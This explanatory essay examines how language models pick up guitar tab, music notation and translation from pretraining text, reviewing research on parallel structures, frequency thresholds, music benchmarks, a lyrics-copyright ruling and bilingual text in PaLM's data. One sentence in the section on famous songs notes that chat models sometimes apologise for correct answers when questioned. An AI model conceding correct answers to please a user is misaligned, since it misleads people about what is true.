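Ordinary documents rarely look like few-shot prompts, so it isn't obvious where models learn to use examples. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suspected that models learn this from "parallel structures", pairs of phrases that follow a similar template in the same stretch of text. One of their examples has "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013".

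To find them, they trained a small GPT-2 model for one step on an earlier phrase, then checked whether this improved its prediction of the last token of a later phrase. The score for a pair was

α = log p(x | c; w′) − log p(x | c; w)

Here x is the last token of the later phrase, c is the text before it, and w and w′ are the model's weights before and after the step. To save computing, the researchers took each step on a batch of 128 earlier phrases. They selected the highest-scoring 5% to 20% of pairs, depending on the run, and replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one. Then they continued pretraining GPT-2 models of four sizes, from 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on the altered text. For comparison, they trained models on the original text and on text with the same number of random tokens replaced elsewhere.

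They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying a word, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. Breaking up the parallel structures reduced accuracy (measured as points above random guessing) by 51.1% on average, while replacing random tokens reduced it by 1.5%. Fine-tuning (training a model further on examples of a task) gave almost the same accuracy in both cases. The models could therefore still learn the tasks, but were much worse at learning them from a prompt.

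Exact repetition accounts for only part of this. Accuracy still fell by 37.9% when the researchers altered only the parallel structures that weren't repeated phrases. It fell by 17.5% when they altered tokens that depend on distant text but aren't part of a parallel structure.

Chen and colleagues couldn't afford to train models from scratch, so they started with models that had already learned from ordinary text. The random tokens may have taught those models to ignore patterns they would otherwise have used. The effect was also smaller in larger models. Accuracy fell from 34.8 to 16.7 points in the model with 345 million parameters, and from 38.7 to 24.0 in the largest. The experiment is still strong evidence that repeated templates in ordinary text support in-context learning, at least in models of this size.

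Guitar tab is full of such templates. Every string line has the same form as the one above it, and many bars repeat an earlier bar with one or two frets changed. Chen and colleagues did not look for music, but the parallel structures they found included text formats and line-break patterns. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, or about nine bars of the sample tab with the simplified tokenizer from the previous section. That is long enough to connect a verse with its repeat. A tab page may therefore give a model practice in using examples as well as in tab.

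### How much text does a skill need?

Tab makes up a small part of any web corpus, so whether a model learns it may depend on how much is there. A careful experiment on this question, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), used invented biographies. The researchers gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They put these facts into sentences from several templates and mixed them with web text, mostly from FineWeb-Edu. They then trained models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence exactly.

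In one set of runs, the share of biographies was fixed and the size of the model varied. Small models remembered almost nothing. Above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%, and that size was smaller when the share of biographies was larger.

In another set, they kept the model fixed and varied the share. These are the average scores over three runs for a model of 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies in the mix:

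| Share of training tokens from biographies | Facts completed correctly |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score about 0.4%. A model with 410 million parameters, given four times as many biographies to learn, scored near zero up to a share of 30% but reached 80% at a share of 40%.

Longer training didn't fix the low accuracy of models below the threshold. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, showing it each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. As the share fell, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially.

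They compare this to packing a knapsack. A model can store only a limited amount of information, and it reduces its loss most by using each unit of capacity where that unit helps most. Storing an invented fact helps in proportion to f, the frequency of the fact in the training data. For web text, the benefit shrinks as the model learns the commonest patterns and moves on to rarer ones. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A · M^(−α), one more unit of capacity reduces it by about

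α · A · M^(−α−1)

The facts become worth storing only when this falls to the level of f. The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should therefore shrink as

f_min ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

From the loss on web text, the researchers estimated α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was fairly close, at 1.152. With that exponent, a model ten times larger could learn facts roughly 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, using the number of visits to a Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how often its facts appear on the web.

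The theory implies that a model can learn more biographies when some are removed from its training data, and experiments confirmed this. With biographies fixed at 20% of the training data, the model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When nearly half were removed and the rest were repeated more often, it completed 39.8% of the remaining facts correctly. When 62.5% were kept, accuracy was only 1.2%.

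Thresholds appeared for procedures too. Gu and colleagues replaced pages about slopes in a mathematics corpus with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Accuracy again stayed low until the model or the share of mathematics in its training data was large enough, then rose quickly. In another task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples. There are about 10^60 possible lists, so it can't have memorised the answers.

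These numerical thresholds can't be applied to guitar tab, because the biographies all had the same form and took up a far larger share of training than tab ever could. Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to blur in real collections, where some facts are much more common or easier to learn than others. For tab, the frequency of each pattern probably matters more than the total share. Every tab helps teach the order of the strings, every tab with a C chord helps teach that chord's shape, and only tabs of a particular song help teach its notes. A model could therefore pass the threshold for learning the layout long before the threshold for learning most songs.

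### Rare songs and repeated pages

Later work supports the idea that larger models learn rarer material. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a frequency cutoff below which a given model doesn't memorise facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references improved with model size and topic frequency, but it compared existing models, so it could not show that frequency was the cause. If the same is true of songs, a model should know the notes of a famous song better than those of an obscure one, even if it formats both tabs equally well.

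The cutoff for how often a fact must appear before a model learns it is rough. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a 1-billion-parameter model through pretraining. Between checkpoints, the model learned some facts that had appeared only one to ten times and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times.

Forgetting may be a large part of why small models miss rare material. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted new tasks into the Dolma corpus at controlled frequencies and trained models from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

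A simpler experiment with 32 mathematical tasks suggested why. Even the small models could have learned any one task, but they had to share their capacity among all of them. When the researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps and then brought it back, small models learned a little of it, then lost it while training on the common tasks. Larger models had already learned the common tasks well, so further training on those changed the models only slightly, and they kept most of what they had learned about the rare task.

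In this simpler setting, Huang and colleagues could also calculate which features a model would keep. They ranked each feature by how often its task appears multiplied by how much of the task the feature explains, and a small model kept only the highest-ranked features. By analogy, layout rules would rank high for tab because they explain most of its characters, while the fret that separates C from A minor would rank lower.

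Repetition can make up for some scarcity. FineWeb keeps copies of a page from different snapshots, so a model may train on the same tab many times. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared repeated text with an equal amount of fresh text. Repeating mathematics four times raised the loss only slightly. For Wikipedia text, two passes did modest harm, and heavier repetition did much more. Tab may resemble both mathematics and Wikipedia text, because a model could learn the layout well enough from a few songs but can't learn one song from repeated copies of another.

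The best number of times to repeat scarce text also depends on the training run. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) mixed a limited supply of French, Swahili, German or mathematical text with general web text. The best number of repetitions rose with longer training and fell when there was more of the scarce text.

### Lessons, theory pages and corrections

A model can also learn about guitar music from pages that contain little or no tab. No published experiment seems to have tested this for music, so the rest of this section is inference.

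Chord dictionaries are the simplest case. Guitarists often write the shape of a C major chord as `x32010`, which gives the fret for each string from lowest to highest, with `x` for a string the player leaves out. The sample tab spreads the same five frets over five lines. Gu and colleagues tested a similar shorthand on real biographies from Wikipedia. They condensed each person's name, birth date and occupation into a short code and added these codes to the training mix. When the codes had 10% as many tokens as the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned 20 times as many. Short restatements let the same facts appear more often within a fixed share of the training text. Chord dictionaries could do the same for chord shapes if the model connects the two notations.

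Lessons may help a model learn tablature because they put the notation beside an explanation in words. A lesson might explain that the numbers are frets and that the bottom line is the thickest string, then give an example. Predicting the example is easier for a model that can use the explanation. Lessons would also help the model associate the notation with the words people use to ask for it, and they are more likely than bare tabs to survive the filters on training data.

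Music theory pages describe relationships that tabs don't state. Training on a sentence such as "the chords in the key of C are C, Dm, Em, F, G, Am and B diminished" could improve a model's predictions of chord charts, piano lessons and tabs.

Forum corrections may be especially useful. Suppose someone posts the sample tab with the first bar copied into the second, and a reader replies, "The second bar should be A minor, so play the second fret on the G string." A model can predict most of that reply from the usual wording of such posts. To predict "second fret" and "G string" with confidence, it has to compare the frets with the chord name and find the mistake. A corrected tab later in the thread would give it another chance to predict the three characters it would get wrong by copying the first bar.

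## How well do models write and read tab and other written music?

A model can format a guitar tab correctly and still write the wrong song, so it helps to separate five abilities: writing in a valid format, reading notes off a page, knowing music theory, meeting several requirements at once, and reproducing a named song. Most published tests cover only one or two of these, and few use tab.

### Early attempts

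The oldest evidence comes from users. In *Interesting prompt ideas*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, someone reported that GPT-3 had generated guitar tabs, "albeit sloppily", from a prompt that contained an example. Another user, a musician, was asking GPT-3 for chord progressions instead because he guessed they would turn out better. The thread contains no tabs, so readers can't tell whether the columns, the notes, or both were sloppy.

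With ChatGPT, people could ask for tab in plain English. Futurism reported on Ava Toton, a 13-year-old guitarist who asked it to "write a guitar solo" and played the result. The tab was simple, and she did much of the work of turning it into a solo. (ChatGPT's tabs later led the notation site Soundslice to add a feature, as a later section describes.)

GPT-4's output still depended on how the user asked. In *ChatGPT (GPT-4) music composition experiments*, Cheng asked for a short piano sonatina in the style of Haydn and got a plan listing which bars would contain which theme, but no notes. He then chose a text format called ABC notation and pasted in a Haydn scherzo, and the model wrote short pieces in the same format.

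ABC notation is common on folk-music sites. Here is a two-bar example, made up for illustration:

```
X:1
T:Walking home
M:4/4
L:1/4
K:C
C E G c | A, C E A |
```

The lines at the top give a reference number, the title, the metre (four quarter notes to a bar), the usual note length and the key. Below them, a capital C is middle C, a lowercase c is the C above it, and a comma lowers a note by an octave. Unlike most tab, ABC gives the length of every note. A single melody reads from left to right in playing order. A program can check whether the note lengths in each bar add up to the metre, which makes ABC more convenient than tab for large tests.

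### Asking for a famous song

Mike G., a guitar teacher who runs the YouTube channel The-Art-of-Guitar, asked AI to tab several well-known rock songs and tried to play along with the originals. According to MusicRadar's *It's not even the same song!*, the AI got much of the text around the music right, including the band names, but the notes were far off. In its tab of Metallica's "Blackened", the opening reminded him of Slayer and the verse reminded him of Testament, both thrash metal bands like Metallica. The tabs for "Enter Sandman", "Sweet Child O' Mine" and "Smells Like Teen Spirit" were little better. He thought some of the riffs would sound cool in a different song.

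MusicRadar doesn't give the model or the date. heise online's *Songsterr uses AI to create fairly accurate guitar tabs* describes what is probably the same video and names ChatGPT and Grok, but gives no versions. The result is therefore weak evidence about current models, and four songs is a small sample. Still, it fits the order of learning suggested in the previous section, since a model that hasn't stored the riff of "Blackened" could sensibly predict something typical of thrash metal.

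Cheng also asked GPT-4 for a simpler tune, "Mary Had a Little Lamb", in ABC notation. When Cheng questioned the answer, GPT-4 apologised for errors and wrote a new version. The apology is weak evidence that the first version was wrong, because chat models sometimes apologise for correct answers.

One task in *ABC-Eval* (2025), a benchmark of ABC notation, works in the other direction, from tune to name. The model must pick a folk tune's title from four options. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 23% and 40% on 60 tunes, where guessing would score 25%. The tunes come from a public collection that has been online for years, so the models' training data may well include them, but most models showed little sign of connecting the notes with the title.

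### Why lyrics may be easier to recall

Models can reproduce the words of some songs much more faithfully. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case that GEMA, a music rights society, brought over the lyrics of nine German songs. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that GEMA used simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of the pop song "Atemlos". ChatGPT, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o, returned lyrics exactly or with slight changes.

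The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as reproduction under copyright law, both inside the models and in their output. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, pay damages and disclose how far it had used them. In the court's view, the exception for text and data mining covers preparing a training corpus but not the training itself.

Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that both sides in the case agreed OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics, so the source of the skill is known. It also says that the invented passages were mostly at the beginning or end of a text. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that the models gave the memorised tokens very high probabilities, often close to 100%.

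The ruling is not final. The official text, LG München I (2025), lists a case number at the higher court, and Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports that OpenAI is appealing. OpenAI argues that its models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that anyone can simply retrieve. That is a dispute about how to describe the model, since the lyrics did come out in response to simple prompts. (The same court also ruled for GEMA in July 2026 against Suno, which generates audio, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*.)

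Comparing these lyrics with Mike G.'s tabs is not a controlled experiment, because GEMA sued over lyrics it already knew ChatGPT could reproduce, and the songs and probably the models were different. Nobody seems to have published results from asking one model for both the lyrics and the tab of the same songs. But there are several reasons to expect lyrics to be easier.

Copies of a lyric mostly agree, so a model sees nearly the same sequence of words many times. Tabs of the same song, however, can differ in spacing, tuning, symbols and choice of string. The official book for Metallica's *...And Justice for All* puts the opening riff of "Blackened" around the second fret of the D string, while Mike G. puts it at the seventh fret of the A string. Both positions give the same pitch, so both tabs can sound right, but learning the text of one gives a model little help in predicting the other.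 Web filters that remove string lines and keep ordinary words further reduce how much tab a model sees compared with lyrics.

Grammar, rhyme and meaning also help a model predict the next word of a lyric, whereas the next fret in a tab is harder to predict because the songwriter could have chosen many different ones. Small differences in certainty compound over a sequence. A model that gives each of 30 correct tokens a probability of 0.99 has a 74% chance of producing all 30 when it samples its output (0.99³⁰). At 0.9 per token, the chance is about 4%.

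Finally, mistakes matter less in lyrics than in tab. Several wrong notes may turn a riff into a different one, while a chorus is still recognisable if its last line is invented.

### Reading notes off a tab

FretBench, a test that one developer published in March 2026, measures whether models can read tab. Each of its 182 questions gives a tab and a tuning, and the answer is the name of one note. According to FretBench's *I asked 14 AI models to read guitar tabs* (2026), the prompt also includes instructions for reading tab, how the strings are tuned and the order of the 12 notes. The test uses four tunings, including Drop D, which lowers the thickest string from E to D, half-step down, which lowers every string by one fret, and Drop Db, which does both.

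Here is a made-up question of the same kind, in standard tuning. What is the second note played?

```
e|---------|
B|---------|
G|-----2---|
D|-------4-|
A|---4-----|
E|-2-------|
```

The leftmost number is on the thick E string and the next is on the A string, so the second note is at the fourth fret of the A string. Four frets up from A (A#, B, C, C#) is C#, the correct answer. A model that read the numbers in the order they appear in the text would choose the 4 on the D string and answer F#. If every string is tuned a half step lower, the A string becomes Ab and the correct answer is C.

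In the first results, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus led with 83.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale scored 0%. The zero should have looked suspicious, because a program guessing among the 12 notes would get about 8% right and have about a one in 7.5 million chance of missing all 182 questions.

A day after the first leaderboard, the developer announced that the grader had been wrong. It looked for a note name that ended at a "word boundary", which is where a letter or digit meets some other kind of character or the end of the text. Since # is neither a letter nor a digit, the search pattern could not accept C# as a whole and read it as C. A correct C# therefore counted as a mistake. Flats such as Db were safe because people type the flat sign as an ordinary b. The answer key also had two errors, both about the fifth fret of an Ab string, which gives Db. The developer removed the faulty condition,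 corrected the key and regraded the stored replies without running the models again. FretBench's *Corrected results* gives the new scores:

| Model | First score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.5% | 94.51% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 77.5% | 94.51% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 0% | 94.51% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 5.5% | 82.97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 74.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.4% | 68.68% |
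| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.5% | 22.53% |
| Llama 4 Scout | about 14% | 13.74% |

A fourth model, Kimi K2.5 with reasoning switched on, tied with the three leaders.

The explanation is incomplete, because the old pattern matched natural notes such as C and G correctly and so shouldn't have reduced a good model's score to zero. The correction gave Qwen 3.5 Plus 20 more correct answers and DeepSeek 172 more, so the wording of DeepSeek's replies may also have caused grading errors. As printed, the repaired pattern would accept the "a" in "answer" as the note A, which could affect grading whenever a reply contains more than a note name.

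It is also odd that four models tied for first place at 94.51%, which means 172 correct answers and ten wrong. The developer mentions ten questions that all 18 models got wrong, and takes this as a sign of a broken grader. If those ten are still in the corrected results, the four leaders answered every other question correctly, and their remaining errors may be errors in the test.

Even with perfect grading, FretBench would show little about what models learned from tabs on the web. The prompt supplies the rules, so a model that had never seen a tab could in principle get full marks by lining up columns and counting. A low score shows difficulty with those steps, and the test doesn't ask models to write tab. It is also one person's project, and no one else has published a check of it.

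Models scored lower on average in less common tunings. In the corrected results, the average score was 68.4% in standard tuning, 63.2% in Drop D, 55.4% with every string a half step down and 50.2% in Drop Db. The training data may be one reason, since models have probably seen the note names of standard tuning most often and may fall back on them. But the less common tunings also need more steps and more flats, so they could just be harder. The developer suspects that tokenizers explain the differences between models but has not tested this.

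*OmniScore-Bench* (2026) tests how well newer models read musical scores from images. On one task, GPT-6 Astra had an error of 23.5 by normalised edit distance, which measures how much the output differs from the correct answer (0 is a perfect match). Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 both had errors of about 46, and Qwen 3.7 Plus had 90.8. On another task, Argon's error was 29.0 and Opus 5.5's was 55.1. Even the best models make many mistakes. Because the models must also find the symbols in a picture, these scores are weak evidence of how well they read tab as text.

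### Valid notation and musical sense

*ABC-Eval* includes nine other tasks, which range from finding the key written at the top of a score to recognising the composer. These are the lowest and highest scores among its seven models:

| Task | Scores | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Find the key, metre or note length in the score | 98% to 100% | 25% |
| Work out one of these fields when it is hidden | 63% to 95% | 25% |
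| Count the bars | 30% to 99% | near 0% |
| Choose the next bar | 27% to 50% | 25% |
| Recognise the composer | 21% to 36% | 25% |
| Recognise the genre | 23% to 35% | 25% |
| Recognise the emotion | 22% to 34% | 25% |

A harder task was to find every bar that contains an error. The best model scored only 27 out of 100 on it, where missed errors and false alarms both lower the score. GPT-5 had the highest overall average, at 55.02.

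The models clearly understood the notation. They could also infer a missing key or metre from the notes, which takes some musical knowledge. Their weak results on composers, genres and emotions are harder to interpret, because the researchers converted those pieces from MIDI, a format that records which notes to play and when, and the software may have produced ABC unlike what people write by hand. Choosing the next bar may also have been harder than it sounds, because the wrong options came from later in the same piece, and folk tunes repeat so much that a "wrong" bar can fit well. The prompts asked for an answer without any explanation, which probably lowered the scores of models that do better when they write out their reasoning.

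Models differ more on music that is rarer in Western web text. In *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation*, Kader, Sazzad and colleagues (2026) gave 33 models 504 multiple-choice questions on the theory of Hindustani classical music, general knowledge about Bengali and Hindustani music, and how a melody in ABC notation should continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.8%, 89.4% and 85.2% on the three parts, while most open models scored between 23% and 40% on theory. However, the theory and knowledge questions were in Bengali, so small models could have failed them because of weak Bengali rather than a lack of musical knowledge.

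The open model Qwen2.5-32B scored 36.2% on theory but 69.3% on continuing melodies. Kader and colleagues suspect that models can find some continuations by matching surface patterns. The wrong options came from other songs and sometimes had a different rhythm, so a model could reject them without understanding the melodic rules.

They then asked the nine best-suited models to write songs in two Bengali traditions, named after the poets Rabindranath Tagore and Kazi Nazrul Islam. Three people with musical training rated 20 pieces from each model. The raters recognised the broad genre in 95% of Gemini's pieces, but the requested tradition in only 40%. Across the nine models, the share of outputs with valid ABC syntax was almost uncorrelated with the share in the right style (−0.06).

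These figures are rough because they come from nine models and 20 pieces each. ABC notation also can't show the continuous slides between notes that are typical of this music, so even a perfect composer would have been at a disadvantage. The models are old by 2026 standards, with GPT-3.5 among the top three on theory. The results still give a reason not to treat valid notation as a measure of musical skill.

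### Spelling chords

Music theory questions with clear rules have become much easier for models. An informal test from July 2026 required the exact spelling of 12 difficult chords in a single prompt. One was a seventh chord with a raised fifth, built on the second note of A-sharp minor. Its notes are played on a piano as C, E, G# and Bb, but their correct names in music theory are B#, D double-sharp, F triple-sharp and A#, because the chord has to use every other letter from B.

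GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 12 correctly, Claude Sonnet 5 got 11 and GPT-5.5 got 10. Among models from 2025, GPT-4.1 got two and Claude Sonnet 4 got none. The comparison isn't quite fair because neither of those two was running in a mode that reasons before answering, so training models to work step by step may explain more of the improvement than any additional music in their data. Newer models didn't always do better, as Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results show that the best models can apply these rules in keys that almost no songs use, but a dozen questions from one person aren't enough to rank models precisely.

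### Several requirements at once

Musicians usually ask for several things at once, such as a 16-bar tune in D minor, in waltz time, that ends on D and stays within a singer's range. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (Liu and Tang, 2026) introduces MusicConstraintBench to test models on such requests in ABC notation. Its 2,180 items use eight kinds of constraint: key, metre, number of bars, pitch range, final note, permitted rhythms, largest leap between notes, and form. A form of AABA, for instance, means that the first, second and fourth groups of four bars must be identical and the third must differ. A program checks each tune, and an answer counts only if it meets every constraint.

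Meta's Llama-3.1-70B wrote a score that the software could parse for 97% of the items in a mixed set, but met all the constraints on only 38%. Across the whole benchmark, it succeeded on 63.0% of the items with one constraint and 4.4% of those with four. If each constraint independently had a 63.0% chance of success, the model would have succeeded on about 16% of the items with four. The gap may exist because satisfying one constraint makes another harder, although the items with four constraints also contained a different mix of constraints.

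The models' main weakness was counting. Llama-3.1-70B and the larger Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, met requests about the key or final note between 72% and 87% of the time. No model without extra training met requests about metre more than 38% of the time, or requests about the number of bars more than 28% of the time. In one example, Llama filled only half of every bar in a tune in 3/4 time. The best model met requests about form, which require copying whole sections exactly, 15% of the time.

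This resembles the expected difficulty with tab, where a model must keep several lines equal in length and aligned. But Liu and Tang tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their results don't show how the strongest chat models would do.

### Practising without sheet music

Liu and Tang also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, to follow these constraints without giving it any example tunes. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For each request, the model wrote eight tunes. A program rejected invalid ones and scored the others:

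reward = 0.7 × (share of constraints met) + 0.3 × (1 if all are met, otherwise 0)

Invalid tunes received 0. With three constraints, a tune earned about 0.47 for meeting two and 1 for meeting all three. On requests about form, a tune could also earn partial credit for bars that matched where they should.

The training method, called GRPO, compares each tune with the other seven written for the same request:

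advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes the tokens of above-average tunes more likely and those of below-average tunes less likely. If all eight tunes get the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. In the first 50 updates, this happened in 55% of groups when only perfect tunes were rewarded, compared with 31% when partial success was also rewarded.

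After 300 updates, or 14,400 practice tunes, the model met every constraint on about 0.80 of the mixed items, up from 0.160. (The abstract gives 0.797, but the results table gives 0.807 and assigns 0.797 to the run with all-or-nothing rewards.) Many of the requests in the mixed set also occurred in the training data, so the results on four constraints are more informative. Training requests had at most three constraints, and none of the complete requests in one set of four-constraint items appeared in the training data. On that set, the share rose from 0.037 to 0.575.

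Part of the evidence suggests that the model already had this skill. When Liu and Tang had the untrained model write 64 tunes for each mixed request and kept the best, at least one met every constraint for 0.637 of the requests. The model could already write suitable tunes, but seldom did so on the first try. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). Further training on only the untrained model's own successful tunes raised its first-try score to 0.543.

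The training seems to have added more for harder requests. With four constraints, the untrained model's success rate reached only 0.050 even with eight attempts. With five to seven constraints, it succeeded on 1 of 900 items, while the trained model's success rate was 0.230 with five, 0.160 with six and 0.087 with seven. More attempts might have revealed rare successes here too, since only the mixed set got 64 attempts. Most plausibly, pretraining and earlier post-training had already given the model the notation and some control over each property, and the new training taught it to combine them reliably.

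The combined skill no longer counts as untaught, because the researchers rewarded it. Outsiders can't tell whether the original model's skill with ABC does.

Surprisingly, training on real music first didn't help. In another run, Liu and Tang trained the model on 12,890 pairs of instructions and tunes, made from a collection of Irish traditional music, before using the same reinforcement learning. It scored only 0.577 on the mixed set. Each of these results comes from a single main run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The scores also measure only how well a tune meets the constraints, so a dull tune can score highly.

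### Systems trained on music

Training a model on music doesn't guarantee that it will beat a general one. ChatMusician is a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained further on music in ABC notation. On the mixed items of MusicConstraintBench, it scored 0.160, the same as the small Qwen model before its music training. Kader and colleagues found that it scored lowest of all 33 models on the South Asian questions, with 12.3%, 11.9% and 1.9%, well below what guessing would score. It sometimes repeated the question or produced meaningless Bengali, so it failed partly because it couldn't follow the test. It also started from a much older general model than most of its competitors.

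Systems made for guitar tab usually perform a narrower task, and most take the notes as input. Many rely on DadaGP, a collection of tabs with its own text format, which avoids the irregular spacing of ASCII tab. *GOAT* (2025) describes the format as a simple vocabulary for strings, frets and playing techniques.

*Fretting-Transformer* (2025) takes the pitches and timing of a piece and assigns each note a position on the guitar neck. One version matched the human tab for 98.19% of notes in the GuitarToday collection, 79.89% in DadaGP and 73.02% in Leduc. A mismatch isn't always a mistake, since the same pitch can often be played in several places. *TART*, a 2025 system that transcribes recordings, assigns strings and frets, then uses fixed rules rather than a neural network to sort the notes by time and fill in the columns of the tab.

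Songsterr, a long-established tab site, also generates tab from recordings. In heise online's tests, it got nearly all the notes right in several rock riffs, but sometimes put them in the wrong place on the neck. A chat model given only a song title has to produce both the notes and their positions from what it learned in training.

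## Can an untaught skill be traced to its source? The case of translation

Translation is easier to trace than guitar tab, because programs can recognise languages and score translations automatically. In an early example, Radford and colleagues filtered non-English pages out of WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly 0.025% of the corpus. They tested GPT-2's translation with a prompt of several lines in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. They took the first sentence that GPT-2 generated as its translation.

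In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found that the training corpora of other supposedly English-only models also contained a noticeable amount of text in other languages, some of it translated. They argued that this text helps explain how such models can handle languages nobody meant to teach them.

### What each method can prove

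A corpus search can show roughly how many examples of a skill the corpus contains. If a thorough search finds almost none, the model probably didn't learn the skill by direct imitation. But a count can't show that the model learned from the examples. A language with many translations in a corpus usually has a lot of ordinary text there too, and either could explain why a model translates that language well.

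An ablation tests the cause more directly. Researchers train one model on the full text and another on text without the suspected source, and keep everything else as similar as they can. If only the first model has the skill, it came from the removed text, at least for models of that size and kind. If both have it, the result is harder to interpret, because other text may have taught the skill or the filter may have missed some examples. Ablations are also expensive, since researchers must train a new model for every question.

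Influence functions avoid the retraining by using the finished model to estimate how its output would have changed if a particular document had been missing from the training data. Researchers can then rank millions of documents by influence, but the ranking is only an estimate, and they still have to retrain a model to confirm it.

### Counting the translations in PaLM's training text

PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, could translate although its developers had not deliberately included translations in its training data. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) suspected that the cause was "incidental bilingualism", their term for bilingual text that a model trains on without anyone intending it. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, they looked for such text in the 780 billion tokens used to train PaLM. Half of the training text came from social media conversations and 27%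 from web pages, with smaller shares from books, computer code, Wikipedia and news.

PaLM trained on blocks of 2,048 tokens, and one block could hold parts of several documents. The researchers split the blocks wherever a document ended, so that two unrelated pages wouldn't look like one bilingual page. A program then labelled the language of each token. A piece counted as bilingual if it had at least ten English tokens in a row and at least five in a row from one of 44 other languages. The threshold was higher for English because the program tended to label too much text as English. By this test, 1.4% of the pieces were bilingual.

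Most of these pieces contained no translation. Of the 100 English–French pieces the researchers read, only 20 contained translations. Another 24 had unrelated text in the two languages, 21 gave names or references in the original language, and 10 switched languages during a conversation. A further 20 had related content that wasn't a direct translation, such as a French quotation supporting a point in an English discussion of a novel. The remaining five were detection errors.

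To find translations automatically, the researchers split the bilingual pieces into sentences and ran them through LaBSE, a model that turns a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers). Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors, even in different languages. For each sentence in the piece's less common language, the researchers found the closest sentence in the other language and measured the distance between the two vectors, u and v:

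distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

They kept the pair if the distance was below 0.6 and it passed some further checks. One of these rejected a pair if one sentence was more than twice as long as the other. In all, 0.34% of the pieces contained at least one pair. The counts for four languages show how widely the amounts varied:

| Language paired with English | Pieces in that language alone | Pieces with a translation | Sentence pairs |
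|---|---|---|---|
| French | 110 million | 1.9 million | 6.6 million |
| Russian | 18 million | 527,000 | 2.1 million |
| Hindi | 1.4 million | 43,000 | 121,000 |
| Gujarati | 147,000 | 1,500 | 5,300 |

Briakou and colleagues report a total of over 30 million pairs, although their figures for the 44 languages add up to about 28 million. Either way, PaLM's training data contained thousands of translated sentences even for languages with little text online. The true number is probably higher, because the search covered only translations to or from English and missed anything shorter than a sentence, such as a phrase with its meaning in brackets.

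Languages with more ordinary text also had more pieces with translations (a correlation of 0.938). Because the two are so closely correlated, it is easy to estimate one from the other, but the counts alone can't show which enabled PaLM to translate.

### How BLEU and chrF score a translation

Both measures compare a model's output with a translation by a person. BLEU counts matching sequences of one to four words:

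BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the output that also appear in the reference translation. B reduces the score of output that is too short. It equals e^(1 − r/c) when the output's length c is less than the reference's length r, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the reference is "she left the kettle on all night" and a model writes "she left the kettle on all evening". The shares of the model's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4, which gives a score of about 81. If the model instead writes "she left the pot on all night", it also gets one word wrong, but no four-word sequence matches, so the score is 0. Researchers therefore pool the counts over a whole test set before they calculate BLEU. A correct translation in different words can still score badly.

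chrF compares sequences of characters, usually one to six characters long:

chrF = 100 · 5PR / (4P + R)

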